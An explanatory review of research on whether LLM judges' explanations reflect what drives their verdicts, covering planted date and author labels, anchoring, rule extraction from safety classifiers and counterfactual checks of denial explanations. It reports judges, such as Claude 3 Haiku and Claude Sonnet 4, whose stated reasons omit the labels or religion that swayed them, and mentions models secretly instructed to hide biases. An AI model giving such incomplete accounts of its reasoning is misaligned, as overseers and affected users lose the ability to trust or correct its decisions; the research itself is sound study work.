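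Their first measure is the verdict shift rate. They define it as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but what they report is a net difference:

verdict shift = (how often the judge picks the first text when it has the "new" label) − (how often it picks the first text when it has the "old" label)

GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when the label was 2025 and 42% of the time when it was 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. A general tendency to pick the first text would raise both figures, so it mostly cancels out of the difference. But any verdicts that moved towards the older label also cancel out against those that moved towards the newer one. The two percentages are therefore consistent with GPT-4o changing its choice on anywhere from 30 to 86 of the 100 pairs.

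The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the proportion of explanations that mention the cue as a reason for the verdict. It was zero for both judges, both datasets and every label. The judges attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Other shifts were smaller. On stories, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 4, which could be chance with only 100 pairs. Labels about the author shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points towards factual answers from an "expert" rather than an "unknown source", and Gemini's by 22 points towards stories by a "human" rather than a language model.

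The reply format may partly explain why the judge's explanations leave out what swayed it. The researchers call these explanations chain-of-thought reasoning, but they are post-hoc, because the judge had to give its choice before its reason. The instructions also told it to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen text was better. A judge following that prompt would probably give a short answer about clarity, whatever had decided its verdict.

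### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It again used 100 pairs from each dataset for each arrangement of labels. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The table gives the results for stories. A positive shift means a preference for the newer story or the educated author.

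| Judge | Shift from date labels (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Shift from education labels (points) | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

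A shift of 71 means that on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever story had the 2025 label. None of its explanations mentioned the date.

On factual answers, the date labels moved Llama 3 70B's verdicts by 37 points, GPT-4o's by 30 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 13, and again none of their explanations acknowledged the labels. (The GPT-4o figures for dates are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs rather than a replication.) Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B did mention the date, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but it still moved their verdicts by 37 and 32 points.

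Preferring newer factual answers may be reasonable, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 may well be out of date. But readers need to know when that is a judge's reason, and four of the six judges never gave it.

The acknowledgment rate covers all explanations, not only those for verdicts that changed, so it doesn't establish that Gemma and Qwen are the honest judges in this experiment. Gemma could in principle have mentioned the date only where it made no difference. The ethnicity results show that judges can mention a label that has little effect on their verdicts. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its explanations and Qwen in 46%, although their verdicts shifted by only 0 and 3 points. How often they mentioned the date also depended on the task. Between factual answers and stories, the rate fell from 46% to zero for Gemma and from 57% to 5% for Qwen, with little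 change in how far the date moved their verdicts.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

If one of two texts is much better, a judge may choose it whatever the label says. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, removed most of the difference in quality. For most of their experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries of a document as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each made 1,000 comparisons in each of five conditions:

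- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** one label attributes a summary to a language model and the other attributes a summary to older software that copies sentences from the source. (For the paraphrases, the second label is false as well.)
- **Flip:** the two labels are swapped.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

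Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the verdicts followed the labels by comparing each condition with Blind. They added up the increases in the share of verdicts for the summary favoured by its label, for the other summary, and for a tie, and then calculated:

outcome anchoring = increase for the favoured summary / sum of all increases

A value of 1 means that all the movement was towards the favoured summary. It doesn't show how much movement there was, so they also report the increase itself.

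To measure how far explanations followed the labels, they looked only at pairs where the verdict had stayed the same, and calculated how much the explanation had changed and whether its wording was closer to a description of the favoured label. The reported change, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale defined as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, is hard to believe. It implies a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, meaning that numerical representations of the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more alike.

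They also tried two ways of reducing the effect of labels. With structured chain-of-thought, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With Proof-Before-Preference, it first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and gives no verdict. It then has to score the summaries from those notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. The table shows how often one of the judges, Zephyr 7B, chose each summary.

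| Method | Blind: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie | Truth: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 510 / 490 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Structured chain-of-thought | 142 / 123 / 735 | 805 / 67 / 128 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 50 / 53 / 897 | 51 / 54 / 895 |

When giving direct verdicts, Zephyr split almost evenly without labels and chose summary 1 every time with them. Structured chain-of-thought helped it recognise ties only when there were no labels, so asking a judge to reason through a list of criteria didn't make it ignore the label.

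The labels hardly changed Proof-Before-Preference's verdicts. That is encouraging, but the method produced ties about 90% of the time, and a judge that nearly always answers "tie" will rarely change its verdict, whatever the label. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, so they can't show whether the method still finds the better summary when there is one.

It's also unclear what the judges were responding to. When the labels were flipped, Zephyr's direct verdicts still favoured summary 1 all 1,000 times, although a judge following the labels' meaning should have switched to summary 2. The paper's main text describes the flipped-label results for direct verdicts as almost no anchoring, but its appendix calls them strong anchoring. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the cause may have been their presence rather than their meaning.

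### What still sways newer judges

Some of these effects have faded in newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same pairwise comparisons to two older judges and to five released in 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8 27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol). They asked each unaltered question twice to see how often a verdict changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the rate at which verdicts changed when a cue was added. The table gives the difference, in changes per 100 verdicts.

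| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Names of a weak and a strong model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

The order of the answers hardly affects the new judges' verdicts, but tone and citations affect them strongly. The citation effect may be sensible, because the judges marked down answers with invented citations, and a made-up source is a reason to distrust an answer. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, because another model rewrote the whole answer to make it sound sad or angry.

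Lukassen and colleagues did not count how often explanations mentioned the cue, but they printed one explanation from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had been told that 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. It chose the better answer and explained that popularity does not measure accuracy. This is a good explanation, but the case was easy because the cue had not changed the verdict.

An earlier judge's score can also sway a judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a revision number and a low, randomly drawn "prior score". This lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts that reached the passing score of 4 fell by 22 and 14 percentage points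 respectively. The judges weren't told that the earlier score was random, so giving it some weight was reasonable. But neither asking for chain-of-thought reasoning nor warning the judges to disregard the metadata reduced the effect in the case the researchers tested.

A third study comes closest to measuring whether recent judges leave out what swayed them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced. The judges could read summaries of both the old and the new standard. In one condition they also saw a line from an official-looking record, which had gaps and so wrongly listed some replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 such errors each judge caught.

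| Judge | With the two texts only | With the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |

In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem, so a user would not learn that the texts and the record supported different conclusions. To see whether the judges lacked a way to report this, Shah and colleagues added an option for saying that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini then reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, while the other judges rarely or never did. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts, but the original reply format had no obvious place to report them. Researchers who find that a judge never mentions a cue should therefore try a format with an explicit option for reporting it.

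### A change that the predictor would not expect

Suppose GPT-4o picks an answer labelled 2025 and explains that this answer is clearer and more complete. A predictor then sees the same two answers with the dates swapped and guesses which one GPT-4o will choose. The answers are as clear and complete as before, so the predictor should expect the same choice. If GPT-4o switches, the failed prediction shows that the explanation left something out. The test can detect this omission only if it includes counterfactuals that change the dates.

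Even then, the score may barely register it. Suppose a researcher tests a judge on 200 counterfactuals, 10 of which change only the dates, and the judge changes its verdict on 3 of those 10. A predictor who relies on the explanation expects no change and gets those 3 wrong. The cost in accuracy is 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. If the predictor is right on 171 of the other 190, the totals are:

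- with the 3 errors: (171 + 7) / 200 = 89.0%
- if the dates had no effect: (171 + 10) / 200 = 90.5%

An accuracy of 89% on 200 cases has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference is smaller than chance variation. A company comparing two judges would have no reason to suspect that dates influenced one of them.

Scoring each varied feature separately would show that the predictor is right only 70% of the time when the dates change, compared with 90% on the other counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they calculated relative risks for features such as race and education, although two features could change at once in their data. Ten cases are too few for a reliable score, however. With 7 correct out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and with 70 out of 100, from about 60% to 78%. The researcher therefore has to write many more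 date changes than would occur naturally and report the results on them separately.

Simulatability gain can hide the problem even when the researcher does this. Without the explanation, a sensible predictor would also expect the date to make no difference and get 7 of the 10 right, so the gain is zero. The gain would also be zero if the judge really ignored dates, because the predictor would then get all 10 right with or without the explanation. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to report the accuracy for each feature as well as the gain.

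Mentioning the date does not always improve predictions. Suppose the judge's explanation is "I preferred this answer because it is more recent." The predictor then predicts that all 10 verdicts will change when the dates are swapped, but only 3 do. This explanation is more honest than the one about clarity, but accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. A helpful explanation would also have to indicate how much the date mattered, for example by stating that the two answers were almost equally good and the date decided between them. This could be a problem for judges like Gemma and Qwen, which often mentioned the date but didn't always follow it. It also matters for Hase and Potts, who use counterfactuals with planted cues to train models to give better explanations.

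### Cues that nobody thought to plant

Swapping dates can show a researcher whether dates affect the judge's verdicts. The same judge might also prefer answers that use British spelling, but date swaps would not reveal that.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. They studied seven models that used chain-of-thought reasoning to make yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Another language model read 30 inputs for each task and proposed factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the system created two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and tested whether the decisions differed. It then checked the reasoning only where the decision had changed, which avoids the problem with the acknowledgment rate described earlier. The system dropped any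 factor that more than 30% of those responses cited as a reason.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first application and as outweighed by good credit in the second, and mentioned religion in neither. Overall, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

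The search also found factors that people might not have thought to test, such as whether a job applicant spoke Spanish or a loan application was written formally. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points, too small to detect reliably with the 100 pairs used in the date experiments. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular factors without mentioning them, and the system found 34 of these 40 planted biases. The system can test only the factors that the proposing model suggests, as they acknowledge, so it may miss others that matter.

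Cue tests become less informative as models improve, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo beyond chance, but only 3 of every 100 by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those 3 changed verdicts leave very few explanations to check, and in the other 97 cases the judge would be right not to mention the order. A judge that ignores the order will pass this test even if its explanations are wrong about everything else. Some cues still work for now. Emotional tone, for example, changed between 29 and 38 of every 100 verdicts among the 2026 judges, which would leave plenty of explanations to check.

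## Checking stated rules and reasons by applying them

Planted cues can reveal omissions in a judge's explanations. Researchers can also test the rules and reasons that the explanations give by applying them. They can turn many explanations into general rules and count how often the rules give the same label as the judge, or change only the facts that an explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Neither result depends on how convincing a reader finds the explanation, which is an advantage because Chen and colleagues found almost no link between plausibility and precision.

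### From single labels to rules for a whole judge

A moderator who had a judge's general rules would not need a separate explanation for every post. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues tried to extract such rules from Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models built to detect harmful text. Such judges often return only a label, so a separate language model writes the explanations.

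Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains one label at a time. In their example, a judge has wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE has four steps:

1. A language model argues for the label "harmful", and a second prompt condenses the argument into short concepts, such as "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery". The same process for "harmless" gives "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
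2. LIME, the word-scoring method that Hase and Bansal tested, finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. "Cut off" pushed it towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
3. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops any concept that they don't support.
4. The remaining concepts go into a template: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

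The DESPITE part can help a developer because it suggests an exception to add to the judge's instructions. However, step 3 only checks that the concepts match some influential words, although Gajcin and colleagues describe them as verified to be enough to flip the label. The procedure doesn't test whether the judge changes its answer when the distressing imagery is removed from the question.

The second algorithm, GloVE, merges many of these explanations into a short set of rules. Suppose the explanations for "harmful" include the concepts "stabbing", "beheading" and "assault". GloVE groups them because their meanings are similar, and a language model proposes names for the group, perhaps "knife crime" and "physical violence". A tool called FactReasoner then estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. An assault need not involve a knife, so "physical violence" covers more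 of the group and GloVE chooses it. GloVE then merges the concepts that imply the name with high enough probability and keeps their links to the DESPITE concepts.

After several rounds of merging, each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF physical violence DESPITE culinary context". Each round weakens the guarantee that a final concept covers the original ones. If the required probability is 0.9, five rounds multiply the guarantee by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) later used GloVE to explain why a model's risk assessments differ between stakeholders.

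### How well the rules fit

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from influential words. The table gives the percentage of each judge's labels that the rules reproduced on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
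| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

GloVE averages 85% for Granite Guardian, against 52% for GELPE. For Llama Guard, GELPE, the simpler method, does slightly better, averaging 80% against GloVE's 78%. But this average overstates GELPE's performance, because on BeaverTails, OpenAIMod and XSTest it scored very low on F1, which penalises rules for missing texts that the judge labels harmful.

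The highest figures are the least informative because they come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful requests. A rule that calls everything harmful would therefore reproduce nearly all the labels of any judge that recognises such requests. XSTest is more informative because it mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On XSTest, GloVE's rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's labels and 60% of Llama Guard's, while always giving the judge's more common label would match at least 50%.

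Small differences in the table may be noise. GloVE matched 83% of Granite Guardian's labels on OpenAIMod in the table, but 74% in a separate experiment. That experiment also tested GloVE without FactReasoner, which verifies the merged concepts. Removing it lowered the match from 99% to zero for Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests, but raised it from 57% to 69% for Llama Guard on XSTest. Verification seems to prevent severe failures but doesn't reliably improve the match.

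### Rules that fit and rules people can use

Gajcin and colleagues also gave the rules to 18 people from their own organisation. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw GELPE's, and everyone predicted whether the judge would label each of ten XSTest prompts harmful or harmless. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two correct answers out of 90 per group, far too small to distinguish from chance.

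The GloVE group gave higher ratings on every question about satisfaction, and the difference in perceived usefulness was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With several questions tested, one such result could easily be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in Hong and Roth's study, where explanations raised confidence much more than accuracy. There was no group without rules, so the study can't show whether either set of rules helped.

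Gajcin and colleagues report that participants struggled to understand the GloVE rules, and see this as a trade-off between rules that are faithful to the judge and rules that people can interpret. This reasoning is sound, because a judge's behaviour has exceptions, and rules can capture them only by adding conditions that a reader has to remember and apply. But poor fit may also have been a problem, since the rules matched only 74% or 60% of the labels on XSTest, and someone who applied them perfectly would still often have been wrong.

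The format probably also made the rules harder to apply. A GloVE rule applies only if the text contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts, but most people would read "despite" as a concession, not a requirement. Two rules can also conflict. The fish question would satisfy both "harmful IF cutting DESPITE culinary context" and "harmless IF culinary context DESPITE cutting", and a reader could not tell from the rules which one takes precedence.

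Newer work measures how much fit a longer rule buys. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extracted rules from six small classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. Each rule adds up the weights of a few variables that are either on or off:

score = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

where *c* is 1 if a variable is on and 0 if it is off, *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A positive score gives one label, and a zero or negative score gives the other. On texts not used to build the rules, one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' labels on average, two reproduced 81.1%, and sixteen reproduced 88.8%. Always giving the more common label would have matched at most 57.2% on any task.

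These rules are short and fit well, but a moderator couldn't apply them by reading a post because their variables measure the classifier's internal activity. J-Miner names the variables after words that may not appear in the text. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both on for a text that contained neither word. A moderator could apply rules based on words in the text, but on five of the tasks those rules reached only 74.6% with 32 words, while a single internal variable reached 80.4%.

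Gao and colleagues also checked whether the rules described the classifiers or just the tasks. On 281 texts where a classifier's label differed from the dataset's, the internal rules matched the classifier's label 66.2% of the time and the word rules 50.9%. When the researchers refitted the rules' weights to the dataset's labels, the internal rules still matched the classifier on 63.7% of these texts. Most of the match therefore came from the method's choice of variables rather than their weights.

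### A true reason that leaves a request denied

When a computer program makes a decision, a researcher can check an explanation of it exactly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) did this for explanations of denied requests. A program decides each request by fixed rules. A language model that has no part in the decision then receives the rules, the request and the result, and explains the program's decision. Four of the seven rule systems control access to computer systems, and the other three encode US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid.

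In one case, a family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit, which is true, and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and applies again, the program will still deny the application because of the home.

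The check is as follows. Another language model lists the facts that the explanation gives as reasons. A computer then determines whether any new values for those facts, with everything else unchanged, would make the program allow the request. If *x* is the original request, Δ the set of cited facts that the person may change, and *D* the program, then:

the explanation passes if *D*(*y*) = allow for some *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ

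The person's request also stays fixed, because telling a student to apply for a different kind of aid would not get them the grant they wanted. The rule systems are small enough for the answer to be exact (the housing rules allow 2,304 combinations of facts). Listing the cited facts is the step most open to error. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the resulting verdicts matched the automatic ones on 95% of them.

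An explanation passes only if it names at least one fact from every reason that is sufficient for the denial. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so the explanation has to mention both the assets and the home. If all the reasons share a fact, changing that fact can remove them all. In one of the access systems, every reason involves the person's role. In the other six systems, no single correct reason was enough for an explanation to pass in 95–100% of the denials that had several reasons.

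This is a form of counterfactual simulation, using the case that matters most to the applicant. Someone who reads only about the assets will expect the second application to succeed. Arunkumar gave such explanations to six language models and asked which facts they would change. The models chose enough facts to overcome the denial in 1–4% of trials when the explanation named one correct reason, and in 11–96%, depending on the model, when it named every reason. The readers were models, but a person would probably not do much better without being told about the home.

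### How often the explanations passed

Arunkumar tested 20 models on 210 denials, nearly all of which had several independent reasons. Pass rates were 92–99% for the five leading commercial models, 44–97% for the four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 23–70% for the eleven smaller open models. The table shows the average pass rate by number of reasons.

| Independent reasons | Smaller open models | Open models with extended reasoning | Commercial models |
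|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The last row comes from only 34 denials, but the decline appears in every group. When a denial has four or more reasons, the applicant would have to change 4.5 facts on average to succeed, so an explanation has many chances to omit one.

Asking for advice directly did not help. When the prompt told three small models to state exactly what the person would need to change, their pass rates changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Asking for every rule behind the denial worked much better, raising Gemma 3 12B's pass rate from 23% to 84%, for example. But it also made the explanations longer, and for most of the small models a larger share of the facts they cited were irrelevant. If the denial can be overcome at all, an explanation that lists every changeable fact always passes, so the check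 needs a separate measure of relevance.

An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the change it recommends would not. When Arunkumar applied the three small models' proposed changes exactly as written, 17–21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25–34% passed the check. No advice could work for some applicants, because a fact they cannot change, such as immigration status, is enough to deny them. The study doesn't measure whether the explanations make this clear to them.

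### Rating reasons and predicting outcomes

Many companies would check explanations by asking another language model to rate them. Arunkumar gave three models the rules, the request and the explanation, and asked for three ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings covered whether the stated reasons were true of the case, whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and the explanation's overall quality.

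The separation score compares the first two questions. It is the probability that the rater gives a higher rating to an explanation that passes the exact check than to one that fails, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Rater | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | Separation, question about reasons | Separation, question about outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
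| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The raters' scores barely distinguished explanations that named a real reason for the denial from those that didn't, with separation scores of 0.54 to 0.56, so the raters seem to have approved almost everything. They weren't necessarily wrong to approve so many explanations. The one about the family's assets, for example, deserves a high rating for truth, even though it fails as advice.

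The question about the outcome asks the rater to predict the result of applying the rules to a changed case, not to give an opinion of the explanation. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B could do this well, but Qwen3.8 27B could not. Without the exact check, a company could not have known which rater to trust.

Asking about the outcome first may also improve other ratings. GPT-6 Luna's rating of an explanation's overall quality had a separation score of 0.94 when the researcher asked for the rating just after the outcome question, and 0.89 when the researcher asked for it alone.

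### When a judge explains its own label

A decision can have several sufficient reasons, no matter who makes it, and the explanation may give only one of them. Suppose a post threatens both a bus driver and a neighbour, and the violence judge cites only the threat to the driver. If the author deletes that threat, the judge still labels the post violent because of the threat to the neighbour.

The pass rates are less likely to carry over, because the models in this study could read the rules they were explaining. Without the rules, Gemma 4 31B's pass rate fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%. A judge has its written policy, but whatever else affects its labels isn't written down. A rater predicting the outcome would face the same difficulty. The check would also no longer be exact, since a judge can give different answers to the same input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues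 note that asking a model for an explanation may alter the decision.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran the closest test on models that explain their own judgements. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the risk of prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice, and the judge named the three kinds of risk that had most influenced its score. The researchers then measured two things for each passage:

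- **Necessity:** how often the score changes when they delete only that passage.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the score stays the same when they delete all the other risky passages.

A true reason can have low necessity. If each of two passages would justify a score of 5 on its own, deleting either one leaves the score at 5, just as the family is still barred because of their home after they reduce their assets. Measuring sufficiency as well helps avoid dismissing such a reason as false.

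In 25.8% of the explanations, a risk the judge had not named was more necessary than one it had named, and in 8.9% an unnamed risk was more sufficient than a named one. These rates are fairly high given that a prompt had at most four risks and the judge could name three. The judges named attempts to bypass a model's safeguards most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A moderator who relied on the explanations would therefore be misled about what the judges respond to.

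The explanations did worse when the models had to choose a financial adviser for a client described by 18 facts. In 57.6% of cases, a fact the explanation left out was more necessary than one of the facts it named. Part of this could be chance, because Pawar and colleagues ran each change only three times and picked the highest-scoring of about 15 unnamed facts. Still, changing the fact that a model ranked first altered its choice 73% of the time, compared with 70% for the strongest unnamed fact.

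A judge could instead state what change would alter its label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such statements and found a trade-off between proposing changes that work and small ones. Small changes matter because a moderator learns little from hearing that a completely different post would get a different label. The models did not try to predict their own answers unless prompted to, and prompting them did not significantly improve the results.

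## Whether a predictable label is a correct one

A moderator who knows what would change a judge's label may still not know whether the label is right. Predictability and correctness can differ widely. On preferences, for example, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 89.0 for models that agreed with people only 66.7% of the time.

### Perfect predictions of wrong labels

Suppose a judge labels a post violent whenever it contains the word "kill", and states this rule in every explanation. A platform runs the judge on 1,000 posts. The word appears in 100 of them, of which 40 are violent and 60 are harmless, such as "Kill the lights, the band is on." Another ten posts are violent but don't contain the word.

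| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled violent | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Labelled not violent | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Anyone who has read one explanation can predict all 1,000 labels. The explanations are also faithful, since the word does decide the label. Yet 60 of the 100 "violent" labels are wrong, and the judge misses 10 of the 50 violent posts. Its overall accuracy is (40 + 890) / 1,000, or 93%, but this is high only because most posts are harmless, and a judge that never labelled anything violent would be right 95% of the time.

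Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, had six models label what teachers were doing in transcripts of maths lessons, such as restating a student's answer or pressing a student for reasoning. Given only definitions of the labels, the models found at least 93% of the remarks that experts had labelled as pressing for reasoning. But experts had given that label to only 15–20% of the remarks the models gave it to. Even with every example from the human coders' manual, this share was still only about 25% for most of the models.

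*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same transcripts, describes a typical mistake in which the model relies on keywords and counts any question starting with "Why" as a press for reasoning. If a judge followed that rule and stated it, its labels would be easy to predict but mostly wrong.

A judge's labels can also be correct but hard to predict from its explanations. A second judge might label all 1,000 posts correctly by considering what each writer means, but explain each "violent" label only by quoting the post's most violent word. A typical explanation would be "The post contains 'kill'." A reader who takes this as the rule will predict "violent" for the 60 harmless posts that contain the word and "not violent" for the ten violent posts that don't. The reader will therefore predict the judge's label correctly for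 only 93% of all posts and 40% of those that contain "kill".

GPT-4's answer about the BLT in Casablanca is a small example of this. It matched the answer in the dataset, but its explanation misled readers about pork belly.

### What a reader gains by foreseeing the labels

The best argument for using simulatability to check labels is that a reader who can predict the labels can spot a bad rule. A moderator who learns that the judge looks for the word "kill" can think of harmless counterexamples, such as "kill time" or "kill the lights", without any statistics.

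The moderator can also foresee errors on posts that nobody has checked. Suppose the platform plans to use the judge on a forum about video games, where 300 of every 1,000 posts contain "kill" and almost none are violent. The judge will wrongly label about 300 of every 1,000, so its accuracy will fall to about 70%. Someone who knows the rule can predict this drop before the judge labels any posts there, but could not predict it from the 93% score on the old posts alone.

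This reasoning works even when the predictions are imperfect, within limits. Suppose a reader correctly predicts a share *p* of the judge's labels, and also knows the right label for every post. The reader can estimate the judge's accuracy by comparing the predicted labels with the right ones. With two possible labels, each failed prediction makes one right label look wrong or one wrong label look right, so:

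|estimated accuracy − real accuracy| ≤ 1 − *p*

For the second judge, the reader would estimate an accuracy of 93% instead of 100%, an error of 7 points, which is the largest the formula allows. Predictors of recent models were right about 80% of the time with explanations, so at that level an estimate could in principle be off by 20 points. It would usually be closer, because some of the mistakes would cancel out.

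Readers can notice a wrong label only if they know the right standard. If a model labels posts by whether they contain the word "kill", a new moderator who thinks the policy bans that word would predict every label and see nothing wrong. Simulation tests don't measure whether readers know the standard, so readers who would never notice an error can still score highly.

Even readers with the necessary knowledge may not use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its predictions. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

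People who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at predicting its output. But in the first two experiments, people who saw how a formula worked corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't. Ignorance about apartments doesn't fully explain this, because on a similar case with two bathrooms, people without a formula made smaller errors than people with a formula.

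The difference nearly disappeared when people were told in a note that an apartment was unusual, which suggests that the details of the formula had distracted them. People who saw the workings also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they first wrote down their own estimates. The formula was far simpler than a language model, but these experiments test the argument for simulatability directly. They suggest that a moderator who has just learned a judge's rule should be asked to look for cases where it fails, because understanding the rule may not be enough to make them look.

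### Explanations that help people check an answer

A reader can also use an explanation to judge whether a label is correct. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation supports this judgement, and distinguish it from simulatability. They asked 19 students whether a model's answers to maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

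When the rater was a language model that had to respond without reasoning first, explanations raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, averaged over three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations are most useful when they provide something the rater couldn't have worked out alone.

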